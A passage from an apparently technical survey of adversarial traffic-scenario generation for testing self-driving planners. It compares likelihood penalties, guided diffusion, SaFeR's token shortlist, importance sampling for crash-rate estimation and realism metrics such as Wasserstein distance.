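|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 517.0 | 1.11 m/s² | 9.4% | 341.4 |
| No prior term | 502.9 | 1.26 m/s² | 9.4% | 474.2 |
| No $L_{\mathrm{init}}$ | 579.2 | 1.19 m/s² | 9.4% | 21.8 |
| No $L_{\mathrm{init}}$, full prior weight for every vehicle | 89.2 | 1.13 m/s² | 9.4% | −2.9 |

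Removing the prior term hardly changed the adversary's NLL, as expected, because the term's weight for the adversary was already close to zero. Much of the plausibility of STRIVE's adversaries must therefore come from the decoder, the bicycle model and the recorded scene they start from. The prior term mostly constrains the surrounding traffic.

Restoring the full weight on the prior lowered the adversary's negative log-likelihood from 579.2 to 89.2. The collision rate across all the scenes that STRIVE tried to alter fell only from 34.6% to 30.5%, so a strong prior did not prevent crashes. Rempe and colleagues describe the resulting collisions as closer to usual traffic.

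The last column shows that a motion can have an NLL of several hundred without being strange. Without the prior term, $L_{\mathrm{init}}$ holds the surrounding vehicles close to their recorded motion, yet their average NLL is 474.2, almost as high as the adversary's. Without $L_{\mathrm{init}}$, they drift towards the motion most likely under the model, and their average NLL is 21.8. The high NLL of nearly unaltered traffic may be partly due to the latent vectors, which STRIVE selects mainly to match the recorded path.

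### Guided diffusion

Diffusion models handle likelihood differently. They learn in which direction to move a noisy path so that it looks more like recorded traffic. Mathematically, this direction is the gradient of the log-density, and a generator can follow it without ever calculating the density itself. Pal and colleagues write the aim of guidance as sampling from

$$p(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{-\beta \mathcal{E}(x)}$$

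Here $q$ is the learned distribution of traffic, $\mathcal{E}$ a cost that is low for dangerous motion, and $\beta$ the strength of the guidance. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log p(x) = -\log q(x) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(x) + \text{constant}$$

This is the penalty method again, with the NLL as the measure of implausibility and $\beta$ setting how much a lower cost offsets a higher NLL. With $\beta = 2$, a path whose cost is 3 units lower can be about 400 times ($e^6$) less likely in ordinary traffic and still have the same density under $p$.

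Strong guidance can therefore make the traffic model generate less realistic driving. Phoolari and colleagues varied the guidance strength in 100 scenes by raising both the weight on pursuing the ego vehicle and the size of each correction. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the rate of collisions between the adversary and the ego vehicle rose from 18.9% to 47.8%, so an engineer who considered only the collision rate would choose the strongest setting. But the adversary's off-road rate also rose, from 2.8% to 5.8%, and the statistical distance from recorded driving rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The average impact speed rose from 4.2 to 7.8 m/s.

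Samplers also follow the formula only approximately. The exact correction is intractable while a path is still very noisy, and Pal and colleagues note that the usual approximation is reliable only near the end of denoising. They therefore steer the adversary during the low-noise stage and use 20 denoising steps, compared with 10 in earlier work. The resulting paths are not exact samples from $p$, so $\beta$ is not a measure of how unlikely a particular path is.

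The cost function can also be learned. In *AdvDiffuser*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) train a small network to predict which latent vectors will lead to collisions, and use its gradient to shift each denoising step. Only this network needs retraining for a new planner. Against a rule-based planner, AdvDiffuser's collision rate was 11.0%, compared with 8.5% for plain replayed traffic, 10.3% for STRIVE and 18.5% for AdvSim. The distance from recorded driving, where lower is better, was 0.025 for AdvDiffuser, 0.026 for STRIVE and 0.035 for AdvSim. But Xie and colleagues gave STRIVE only 20 rounds of optimisation, a tenth of what its developers used, so the small lead over STRIVE is weak evidence that AdvDiffuser is better.

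Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, put an explicit price on leaving normal traffic. They treat guidance as a steering force $u_t$ applied during denoising, and use the identity

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|u_t / g(t)\big\|^2\,dt\right]$$

where $g(t)$ is the noise level. The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between steered traffic $p_u$ and unsteered traffic $p_0$. It is the average, over steered samples, of the logarithm of how much likelier each sample is with steering than without. A penalty on the squared force therefore limits how far the generated traffic as a whole can move from the model. Steering only a few vehicles lowers the cost further.

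The identity describes an average, so it can miss a few very strange scenes among many ordinary ones. The integral also leaves out the jump that occurs when the generator blends in a coarse, rule-based path partway through denoising. Guo and colleagues report that their method improves collision discovery over the strongest rivals by 9.0% on nuScenes and by up to 21.4% on nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving.

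### SaFeR's shortlist of probable motions

SaFeR replaces the exchange rate with a cut-off. Cui and colleagues start from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a motion token $w$ if a collision is going to follow:

$$P(w \mid \text{collision}, \text{history}) \propto P(\text{collision} \mid w, \text{history}) \cdot P_\theta(w \mid \text{history})$$

The first factor on the right measures danger, and the second comes from the traffic model. SaFeR uses the second factor only to choose a shortlist of 20 high-probability tokens, rather than multiplying the two factors. It then resamples the adversary's next motion from this shortlist based only on danger and whether the ego vehicle can still escape.

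This stops the adversary from choosing an absurd motion just because it is dangerous enough, at least in a single step. But the cut-off depends on rank, and a token's rank is a poor guide to its probability. If the model gives 99% of the probability to five tokens, the other fifteen of the top twenty share at most 1%, and SaFeR may still pick any of them. At a busy junction, where a driver might reasonably do many things, the twenty-first token may be ordinary, but SaFeR will exclude it. A cut-off based on total probability, such as the smallest set of tokens that covers 95%, would adapt to both cases.

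Cui and colleagues tested SaFeR on 1,000 Waymo scenes with a replayed ego vehicle. They compared it with other methods, including Adv-BMT, the diffusion-based SAFE-SIM, the gradient-based ReGentS, and FREA, which uses an estimate of whether the ego vehicle can escape. The last two columns measure how much the distributions of the adversary's motion differ from those of recorded motion, with zero meaning they are identical.

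| Generator | Collision rate | Realism deviation, speed | Realism deviation, acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adv-BMT* | 91.5% | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 0.259 | 0.614 |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 0.213 | 0.566 |

SaFeR comes closest to recorded driving but causes more collisions than every other method except *Adv-BMT*. On nuPlan, its lead over SAFE-SIM nearly disappears, with a collision rate of 75.7% against 74.9% and an acceleration deviation of 0.510 against 0.519. A shortlist can therefore match or beat guided diffusion, but these results don't show that it is much better.

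The size of the shortlist matters more. Increasing it from 20 tokens to 50 added few collisions but tripled the speed deviation, from 0.161 to 0.495. Reducing it to 10 prevented most of the collisions but lowered the deviation only to 0.153. The best size depends on how finely the engineer divides accelerations and turning rates, so finding it for a different model would require a new experiment.

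### Rare, impossible or merely unfamiliar

Low likelihood can mean that a motion is impossible, or that it is possible but absent from the training data. Rempe and colleagues found that STRIVE had difficulty generating a parked car pulling out, a familiar hazard, because such motions are rare in nuScenes. Engineers can catch many impossible motions with the physical checks and add data to cover more of the possible ones. Cui and colleagues trained SaFeR on a Waymo dataset with more than 500 hours of driving, compared with about five and a half in nuScenes, and SaFeR did generate a parked car pulling out. But larger collections of ordinary driving still contain hardly any crashes, so the model remains least reliable in the last second before impact.

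High likelihood doesn't guarantee that a motion is sensible either. When Rempe and colleagues sampled ordinary traffic from their model, without any attack, 10.6% of the paths left the drivable area. STRIVE's adversaries left it in 10.8% of the scenes in the Bicycle comparison. Much of their off-road driving may therefore come from the traffic model rather than the attack.

### Scores from different models

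An NLL has no universal scale. If a model gives a density to a path of 12 points with two coordinates each, switching from metres to centimetres raises the NLL by 24 × log 100, or about 110, although the car's motion is unchanged. STRIVE scores 32 latent numbers per vehicle, SaFeR's model gives probabilities to discrete tokens, and adaptive stress testing measures distance from a hand-set mean, so nobody can rank scenes from the three systems by comparing their scores.

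Even a single model's scores depend on the scenes. STRIVE's adversaries averaged 323.4 against the replayed ego vehicle and 517.0 against the rule-based planner, in different sets of scenes. A fair comparison should use the same model and the same seed scenes for every generator, and report the score of the unaltered recordings. None of the generators should have used the scoring model.

The quality of the model also matters. When Cui and colleagues replaced the attention mechanism in their traffic model with a plainer one but kept the rest of SaFeR, the adversary's speed deviation rose from 0.161 to 0.205. Whether a motion is among the 20 most probable depends on the model used to rank them.

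### Searching for the model's mistakes

Any learned model has regions where it gives a high likelihood to poor driving. A random sample will seldom land in one, but a search that rewards both danger and likelihood will tend to find them. In the experiment with the full prior weight, the likelihood score changed far more than other measures of the adversary's driving. Its NLL fell by 85%, while its acceleration changed by 5% and its off-road rate did not change. Rempe and colleagues call the surrounding vehicles' low scores trivial in the version without $L_{\mathrm{init}}$, because the prior term was then the only thing regulating those vehicles.

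SaFeR's step-by-step limit leaves a similar gap, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If every token is 20 times less likely than the most likely one, then after eight seconds, or 16 tokens, the whole motion is about $7 \times 10^{20}$ times less likely than one made of the most likely tokens. Adding a limit on the likelihood of the whole motion would close this gap.

Engineers can reduce the problem by judging the finished scenes with measures that the search did not optimise. *RiskFlow* (2026) warns that collision rates may come from excessive acceleration or off-road driving, both of which are easy to measure without a traffic model. A separately trained second model also helps, but it may share the first model's blind spots if both were trained on the same recordings.

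### Likely is not the same as typical

With many dimensions, the motion with the highest density may look nothing like the motions a model normally produces. The crosswalk problem of Koren and Kochenderfer has six numbers per step and up to 50 steps, or up to 300 numbers. If all 300 are drawn from the Gaussian, the sum of the squared distances averages 300, so the NLL without its constant is about 150, and nearly every sample falls between 110 and 190. A pedestrian who walks at constant velocity in front of a perfect sensor gets the best possible score, 0, but the model would almost never generate such a sequence.

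A search for the most likely failure therefore favours unnaturally clean motion. In the scene where the tree search scored −71 without sensor noise, it scored −131 with it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* treats the leftover noise as a weakness of the tree search, but a real sensor always has some noise, so having none would be stranger.

One remedy is to compare a scene's score with the range that recorded or freely sampled traffic receives, and to treat scores above or below that range as suspect. Checking single steps also helps, because a total can hide an extreme one. In the earlier example, the 6-sigma lunge gives a sum of squares of 36, compared with an average of 20. About 1.5% of ordinary 20-step sequences score at least that high, so the total looks only mildly unusual. But an action of 6 sigma or more should occur in only about one sequence in 25 million.

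The same distinction limits what we can learn about safety from the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues argue that its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that the search can get stuck at a local one. Even at the true maximum, the bound applies to each failure separately. A planner with one fairly likely way to crash may be safer than a planner with a million ways that are each a thousand times less likely, because the million probabilities add up to a total 1,000 times as high.

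## How often such a scene would occur on real roads

Engineers can use likelihood scores to rank failures, but not to predict how many crashes a planner will have. For that, they also need to know how often the seed scene occurs and how often the planner fails in it. Suppose the ego vehicle comes up on a slower car in the next lane once every 5 miles, one such driver in 10,000 cuts in with a gap of 10 m or less, and the planner then crashes one time in 20. The planner will have this crash once every 5 × 10,000 × 20 = 1 million miles. A learned traffic prior can supply only the cut-in rate of one in 10,000. Its score also applies to one exact motion, which no driver will repeat, so an engineer has to add up the probability of a class of similar motions.

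The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. If the planner crashes in a fraction $\mu$ of runs, the relative standard error after $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$. For a planner that crashes once in 10 million runs, reducing this error to 10% takes about a billion runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets an engineer test in dangerous traffic and still estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in natural traffic, $q(x)$ its probability under an adversarial generator, and $F(x)$ equal to 1 if the planner fails and 0 if it does not. Then

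$$\mu = \sum_x F(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \quad x_i \sim q$$

The second step multiplies and divides by $q(x)$. The last step replaces the sum with an average over $n$ scenes drawn from the generator. The estimate leaves out any failure the generator cannot produce, so the generator must be able to produce every failure that can occur in natural traffic.

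Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 adversarial scenes and the planner crashes in 200 of them, each with a weight of 0.0001, meaning that natural traffic produces these scenes 10,000 times less often than the generator does. The raw crash rate is 20%, but the weighted estimate is 200 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 natural runs. The standard error is about 6% of that estimate. Counting crashes in natural traffic would take about 12.5 million runs to reach the same precision.

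A few large weights can ruin the estimate. Suppose the generator also produces a second kind of crash, on average only once in 1,000 runs, but with a weight of 0.1. This adds 0.0001 to the true rate, bringing it to 0.00012. About 37% of 1,000-run batches will contain no such crash, and their estimates will be near 0.00002, about a sixth of the true rate. Their standard errors will still be about 6%, because the engineer can calculate them only from crashes that occurred. A batch with one such crash will give roughly the right answer, but most of that answer will come from a single run.

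More runs reduce this problem but do not correct errors in $p$. If the traffic model makes drivers cut in dangerously ten times too often, the weights of those crashes are ten times too large, however many scenes the engineer simulates. Ding and colleagues call the first problem sampling uncertainty and the second modelling uncertainty.

### Finding crashes without losing count

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a 2 km stretch of California motorway with five other vehicles around the ego vehicle. For $p$, they trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in public motorway recordings and used the differences between the networks to model how driving varies.

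O'Kelly and colleagues found $q$ with the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of scenes, selects roughly the most dangerous 1%, weights them by $p/q$, moves $q$ towards them and repeats. In the resulting traffic, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it drove 20% faster. They limited how far $q$ could move, to keep the driving reasonably human and the weights numerically stable.

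They counted runs in which the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives their estimates for a threshold of 0.14 seconds.

| Method | Runs for the estimate | Dangerous events per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |

With equal numbers of runs, importance sampling has the smaller standard error, but finding $q$ for this planner took another 500,000 runs. If O'Kelly and colleagues had spent all 600,000 on plain sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.6, roughly half that of the weighted estimate. Importance sampling saves runs overall when the event is rarer or finding $q$ takes fewer runs.

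For a second planner, which drives from camera images, the weighted estimates were below the plain ones at all four thresholds, in one case by about 2.5 standard errors. This pattern would appear if the sample missed a few large weights, but it could also be chance, because the four estimates share the same runs. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, later applied adaptive importance sampling to OpenPilot, a commercial system from Comma AI.

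Importance sampling becomes harder as the generator alters more of the scene, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all the altered actions. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, use a lower bound on the variance of a single run's contribution:

$$\sigma^2 \ge \mu^2\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

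Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal $q$, which would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions, and the $q$ in use. $D$ grows in proportion to the number of altered actions. If each altered action adds 0.1, altering eight cars at ten moments gives $D = 8$, and reaching a 10% error requires at least 298,000 runs. Altering one car at five moments gives $D = 0.5$, which lowers the minimum to 65 runs.

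Feng and colleagues therefore alter as little as possible. In their natural traffic, every car chooses one of 33 actions each second (31 accelerations and two lane changes), with frequencies taken from recorded driving in Michigan. For each nearby car and each action $u$, the simulator multiplies the natural probability $p(u)$ by an estimate of the chance that the action will lead to a crash with the ego vehicle. Call this product $V(u)$. If any car's products add up to more than a threshold, the car with the highest total becomes the adversary for that second, and the simulator draws its action from

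$$q(u) = \varepsilon\,p(u) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u)}{\sum_{u'} V(u')}$$

All other cars drive naturally. Since $q(u)$ is never less than $\varepsilon\,p(u)$, the weight of one action cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$, or 2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. This limit protects the estimate when the predicted crash chances are wrong, although the weights of several altered actions in one run can still multiply to a larger number. The simulator altered fewer than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres, or one or two in a typical 400 m run. One planner crashed in 4.6% of runs, which weighting converted to one crash per 1.54 million miles. On average, a crash in the simulator therefore counted as about 3.5 millionths of a natural one.

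That simulator relied on a hand-built procedure to choose adversarial actions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues instead trained a neural network to set the probability of an adversarial action. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because most of the training data come from moments with no danger. Dense reinforcement learning removes those moments and joins up the rest. In a simpler experiment, where the only goal was to make the planner's car crash, it removed 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause crashes, while reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

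For the frequency estimate, the network's reward penalises each crash by the product of two weights, one for the $q$ that the network is learning and one for the $q$ that generates its training data. This teaches the network to favour crashes with small weights, which lowers the variance. When Feng and colleagues generated the training data with the network's own changing $q$, the crash rate rose during training, but the final estimate of the natural rate was too low. A network that causes more crashes can therefore give a less accurate estimate of the natural rate. They fixed the problem by generating the data with a fixed $q$.

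The next table compares the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, first planner, 400 m | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| 2021 method, second planner, 400 m | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
| Dense learning, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
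| Dense learning, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Dense learning, German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Dense learning, real car at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last test, a real car drove around Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, while its software received simulated traffic. Both studies describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average they match the crash rate in *simulated* natural traffic. No surrounding car in the 2021 simulator brakes harder than 4 m/s², so an emergency stop at 8 m/s² has a frequency of zero there, however often it happens on real roads.

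### Making natural traffic crash at the right rate

A traffic model can reproduce ordinary speeds and gaps and still get the crash rate badly wrong. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They report that the error in the model's crash rate was several orders of magnitude larger without a correction for dangerous moments than with it.

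The correction works as follows. When the model predicts that two cars are about to collide, the simulator either lets the crash happen, with some acceptance probability, or passes the motion to a second network that steers the cars apart. Yan and colleagues start with a single acceptance probability and adjust it after each round of simulation:

$$\text{new probability} = \text{old probability} \times \frac{\text{real crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}$$

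They then give each type of crash its own probability, so that the mix of crash types is right as well. The final model produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per km, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout. Since they tuned the model to match this rate, the agreement shows only that the tuning worked. They did not tune for crash severity or the timing of near misses, so it is better evidence that both were close to the real distributions.

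The real rate at this roundabout is also about 65 times the Michigan average per mile, so a frequency measured there would be badly wrong for most other roads.

The estimated frequency also depends on the distribution assumed for human error. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two models of how far drivers depart from their expected behaviour. For both human-driven and automated vehicles, simulations with a Gaussian model produced far too few crashes, while those with a shifted power law produced crash rates that did not differ significantly from the real ones. The models differ in how quickly large departures become rare. A departure of at least 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one of at least 4 under a Gaussian, but only 16 times rarer under a simple power law with an exponent of 4. This is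 a reason to be cautious about frequencies calculated from hand-set Gaussians, such as the pedestrian model in the adaptive stress testing examples.

The most recent large test is in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its simulation of Mcity produced 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan crash data. This match is probably not independent evidence either, since several of the same researchers had tuned the roundabout model to crash records. Mcity is also a small urban test site, so there is no particular reason to expect its crash rate to equal a whole state's.

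In this traffic, the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Even a tenfold error in the traffic model would not change the conclusion that this planner crashes far more often than people do, but it would matter for a planner whose crash rate is close to that of human drivers. None of these studies directly checks a planner's estimated crash rate against its own record on public roads.

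### "Reasonably foreseeable" scenarios

Regulators also need to decide which rare events a vehicle must handle. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which the EU applies, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The EU's 2022 rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require the driving system to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in the conditions it is designed for. Foreseeability concerns how often a scene occurs, while preventability is usually judged by comparison with a competent human driver.

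ISO 34502 is the engineering counterpart. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a framework for scenario-based testing of hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. The standard uses the same idea of a reasonably foreseeable range to limit which scenarios engineers have to test.

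"Reasonably foreseeable" has no obvious numerical definition, and *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) is one attempt to provide one. In general, engineers can derive a foreseeable range by collecting many recorded examples of a manoeuvre, describing each with a few parameters and fitting a joint probability distribution to those parameters. They then multiply the probabilities by how often the manoeuvre occurs per hour or per mile, and set the boundary at the lowest frequency they consider foreseeable.

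The distribution has to cover the parameters jointly, because drivers may sometimes leave a gap of 4 m and sometimes close in at 15 m/s, but hardly ever do both at once. If engineers set a separate range for each parameter, the most extreme test scenarios will contain combinations that nobody has driven.

The cut-in test by Liu and colleagues uses recordings to set such limits. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and described each by the distance between the two cars and their relative speed. For every combination, they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a crash and compared it with how hard human drivers brake in cut-ins. A case is high-risk if it needs braking in the hardest 1% of human responses, and "infeasible" if it needs harder braking than any human in the data achieved. Test cases come from the low, medium and high risk levels, with extra ones from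 the high level. These levels describe how demanding a case is once a cut-in has begun, so they are not frequencies per mile. Autoware.Universe avoided a collision in all 36 of its cut-in cases, but collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

A kind of cut-in that never appears among the 11,701 recorded examples could still make up as much as 0.026% of all cut-ins (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If a car meets one cut-in every 10 miles, a fleet that drives a billion miles could meet this unseen kind about 26,000 times. At the same rate, setting the boundary at one event per 100 million miles would require an engineer to estimate a probability of one in 10 million cut-ins, about 850 times smaller than the share that one example represents in the dataset. That estimate has to come from the tail of the fitted distribution, where the choice between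 a Gaussian and a power law matters most.

### Rare scenes and large fleets

There is a reasonable case for setting very rare scenes aside. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that no planner can be safe in every scenario, because other drivers can always cause a crash, and that engineers should use probability to decide which failures to fix first. Working on one-in-a-billion scenes also leaves less time for ordinary failures, which may do more harm. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

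A scene that occurs once per 100 million miles will probably never happen to an individual driver, but a fleet that drives a billion miles a year will encounter it about ten times a year. All the fleet's vehicles may run the same planner, so if one fails in that scene, the others probably will too, whereas human drivers vary in how they react. However, a company can correct the planner in every vehicle after the first failure, which nobody can do with human drivers.

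At the Michigan rate, human drivers would have about 3,000 crashes in a billion miles. Ten more from one rare scene would add 0.3%, which is a poor reason to delay a planner that is otherwise much safer. But a thousand such scenes would add 10,000 crashes if each always made the planner crash. How rare a scene looks also depends on how finely the engineer divides the scenes. "A cut-in at close range" may be common, while "a cut-in by a red van at dusk with a gap of 4.1 m" looks rare enough to ignore, even if the planner fails in both for the same reason.

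A limit on total harm avoids this problem. The EU's 2022 rules give an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 30 mph, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours, so the target would allow about three deaths. A scene that occurs ten times in that distance would exceed the target if it killed someone each time, but would not count towards it if it only dented a bumper. An engineer therefore needs to know both how often a scene occurs and how severe the crash would be before setting it aside.

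## Statistical similarity to recorded driving and recorded crashes

Many papers on adversarial generators report realism deviation, the distance between generated and recorded motion, because it is easier to compute than how often a scene occurs. Estimating that frequency takes a calibrated traffic model and thousands of simulated runs. Cui and colleagues used realism deviation to compare SaFeR with other generators.

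### Two distances and one emergency stop

The usual choice is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorDrive*, calculate it for two batches of equal size by sorting each batch and comparing the values in order:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right|$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest recorded value and $y_{(i)}$ the $i$-th smallest generated one. If the recorded accelerations are −1, 0 and 1 m/s² and the generated ones are −4, 0 and 1 m/s², the distance is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 m/s². The distance has the same unit as the values.

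Some researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. They sort the values into bins, which gives a recorded distribution $P$ and a generated one $Q$, and compare each with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It depends on the width of the bins but does not account for the distance between them. For example, if no recorded car brakes harder than 5 m/s², generated braking at 6 m/s² raises the divergence as much as generated braking at 16 m/s². The Wasserstein distance would be larger for the harder braking.

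Both measures change little in response to a short emergency. Suppose an adversary matches a recorded car exactly for 59 seconds of a minute, but brakes at 8 m/s² in the remaining second while the recorded car holds a steady speed. With one acceleration value per second, the Wasserstein distance is 8/60, or about 0.13 m/s². The distance equals the difference between the two means whenever one batch differs from the other only by harder braking, so the 59 matching values do not affect it. A car that accelerates 0.13 m/s² less than the recorded one in every second, which no passenger would notice, has the same distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.008 if no recorded car brakes that hard.

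The distance therefore depends heavily on how much ordinary driving the batch contains. In a five-second clip of the adversary alone, the same stop gives a distance of 8/5 = 1.6 m/s². Pooling that clip with clips of 11 other cars that drive as recorded brings the batch back to 60 seconds of driving and the distance back to 0.13 m/s².

### Composite scores

Researchers often merge several distances into one number. Jiang and colleagues, for example, pool data from the ego vehicle and the adversary, calculate one distance for speed and one for acceleration, and average the two. In AnchorDrive, a language model plans a crash and a diffusion model turns the plan into smoother paths. In LD-scene, a language model writes the cost function for a diffusion model, and in LLMscenario, a language model edits the paths directly. On German motorway recordings, the average distance was 1.15 for AnchorDrive,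 0.72 for LD-scene and 7.64 for LLMscenario.

This average combines a speed distance in m/s with an acceleration distance in m/s². Measuring speed in km/h would multiply the speed distance by 3.6 and could change the ranking. On a motorway, speeds can differ by 10 m/s while most accelerations stay within 1 or 2 m/s², so speed probably dominates the average. LLMscenario's 7.64 could come from cars that travel at the wrong speed or from cars that brake impossibly hard, and an engineer would need the two separate distances to tell which.

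CCFM, the generator that steers the adversary towards a chosen type of collision, comes with a different composite. Li and colleagues first calculate a realism deviation, using Wasserstein distances between normalised histograms of forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk. They then combine it with the off-road rate of the surrounding traffic. Their published scores fit this formula:

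$$\text{realism score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{lowest off-road rate}}{\text{own off-road rate}} + \frac{\text{lowest deviation}}{\text{own deviation}}\right)$$

"Lowest" means the lowest among the generators in the same comparison. The results below are for eight-second simulations on nuScenes.

| Generator | Collision rate | Realism deviation | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.49 | 1.00 |
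| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

CCDiff, another diffusion-based generator, gets a perfect score but causes a collision in only one scene in 25. A generator that hardly attacks will usually score well on this measure.

The score also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. The same CCFM results score 0.72 here, 0.71 beside versions that use weaker guidance or none, 0.96 beside versions with fewer collision constraints, and 1.00 beside versions restricted to a single type of collision. Li and colleagues label the scores as relative to each comparison, but quoting one alone will mislead people.

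Adding a generator to the comparison can even reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose generator A has an off-road rate of 2% and a deviation of 0.8, while B has 4% and 0.5. When only these two are compared, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.75. Adding a third generator with an off-road rate of 0.5% and a deviation of 2.0 lowers A's score to 0.44 and B's to 0.56.

The uncombined deviation is easier to interpret, provided that the traffic model's own deviation is reported with it. CCFM's deviation on nuScenes is 0.78, but its traffic model has a deviation of 0.77 without any attack. Most of CCFM's deviation therefore comes from the traffic model. The small difference does not prove that the adversary drives normally, because the measure covers every car in the scene and one adversary has little effect on it. The deviation also depends on the recordings used for comparison. On nuPlan, CCFM's is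 only 0.33, the same as SAFE-SIM's.

### How large is a large distance?

A distance of 0.89 m/s² is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two batches of real driving would be. Zeng and colleagues, who generate attacks from formal descriptions of each scenario, measured this by splitting the recorded vehicles at random into two halves and averaging the Wasserstein distance between the halves over 200 splits. They then compared adversaries with the recordings, both before the attack, when the cars still followed the seed scene, and afterwards. Their second source of scenes, CommonRoad, is a public collection of test problems for planners.

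| Compared with recorded vehicles | nuScenes, acceleration (m/s²) | nuScenes, jerk (m/s³) | CommonRoad, acceleration (m/s²) | CommonRoad, jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half of the recordings against the other | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Adversaries in the seed scenes | 0.47 | 1.51 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Adversaries in the generated attacks | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.68 |

Two samples from the same source always differ a little by chance, so 0.15 m/s² is a rough noise level for nuScenes. The attacks are about six times as far from the recordings. The adversaries were already 0.47 m/s² away before the attack, because the nuScenes seeds come from a diffusion model. The CommonRoad seeds are only 0.04 m/s² away, probably because they are recorded cars, so nearly all of the distance there comes from the attack.

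A Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the two distributions' means, so the average acceleration of the nuScenes adversaries is within 0.89 m/s² of the recorded average. Over the five seconds that Zeng and colleagues score, the average adversary's change in speed therefore differs from the recorded average by at most 4.5 m/s (16 km/h), a speed change that many drivers make when braking at a yellow light.

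For jerk, by contrast, the attacks on nuScenes are closer to the recordings (0.83) than the seeds are (1.51). Zeng and colleagues explain that their solver smoothed the diffusion model's jittery output. An attack can therefore improve a realism score by removing a flaw in the seed, even though the attack makes the driving more unusual.

The distances also don't measure where the cars are. A rival method, which minimises a hand-weighted sum of attack and safety terms, has an acceleration distance of 0.86 on nuScenes, almost the same as the 0.89 for Zeng and colleagues' method. But it moves the adversary an average of 8.6 m from its seed path, compared with 4.8 m for theirs. Someone who wants to keep the original scene recognisable would prefer the smaller change, but the acceleration distance does not reflect this difference.

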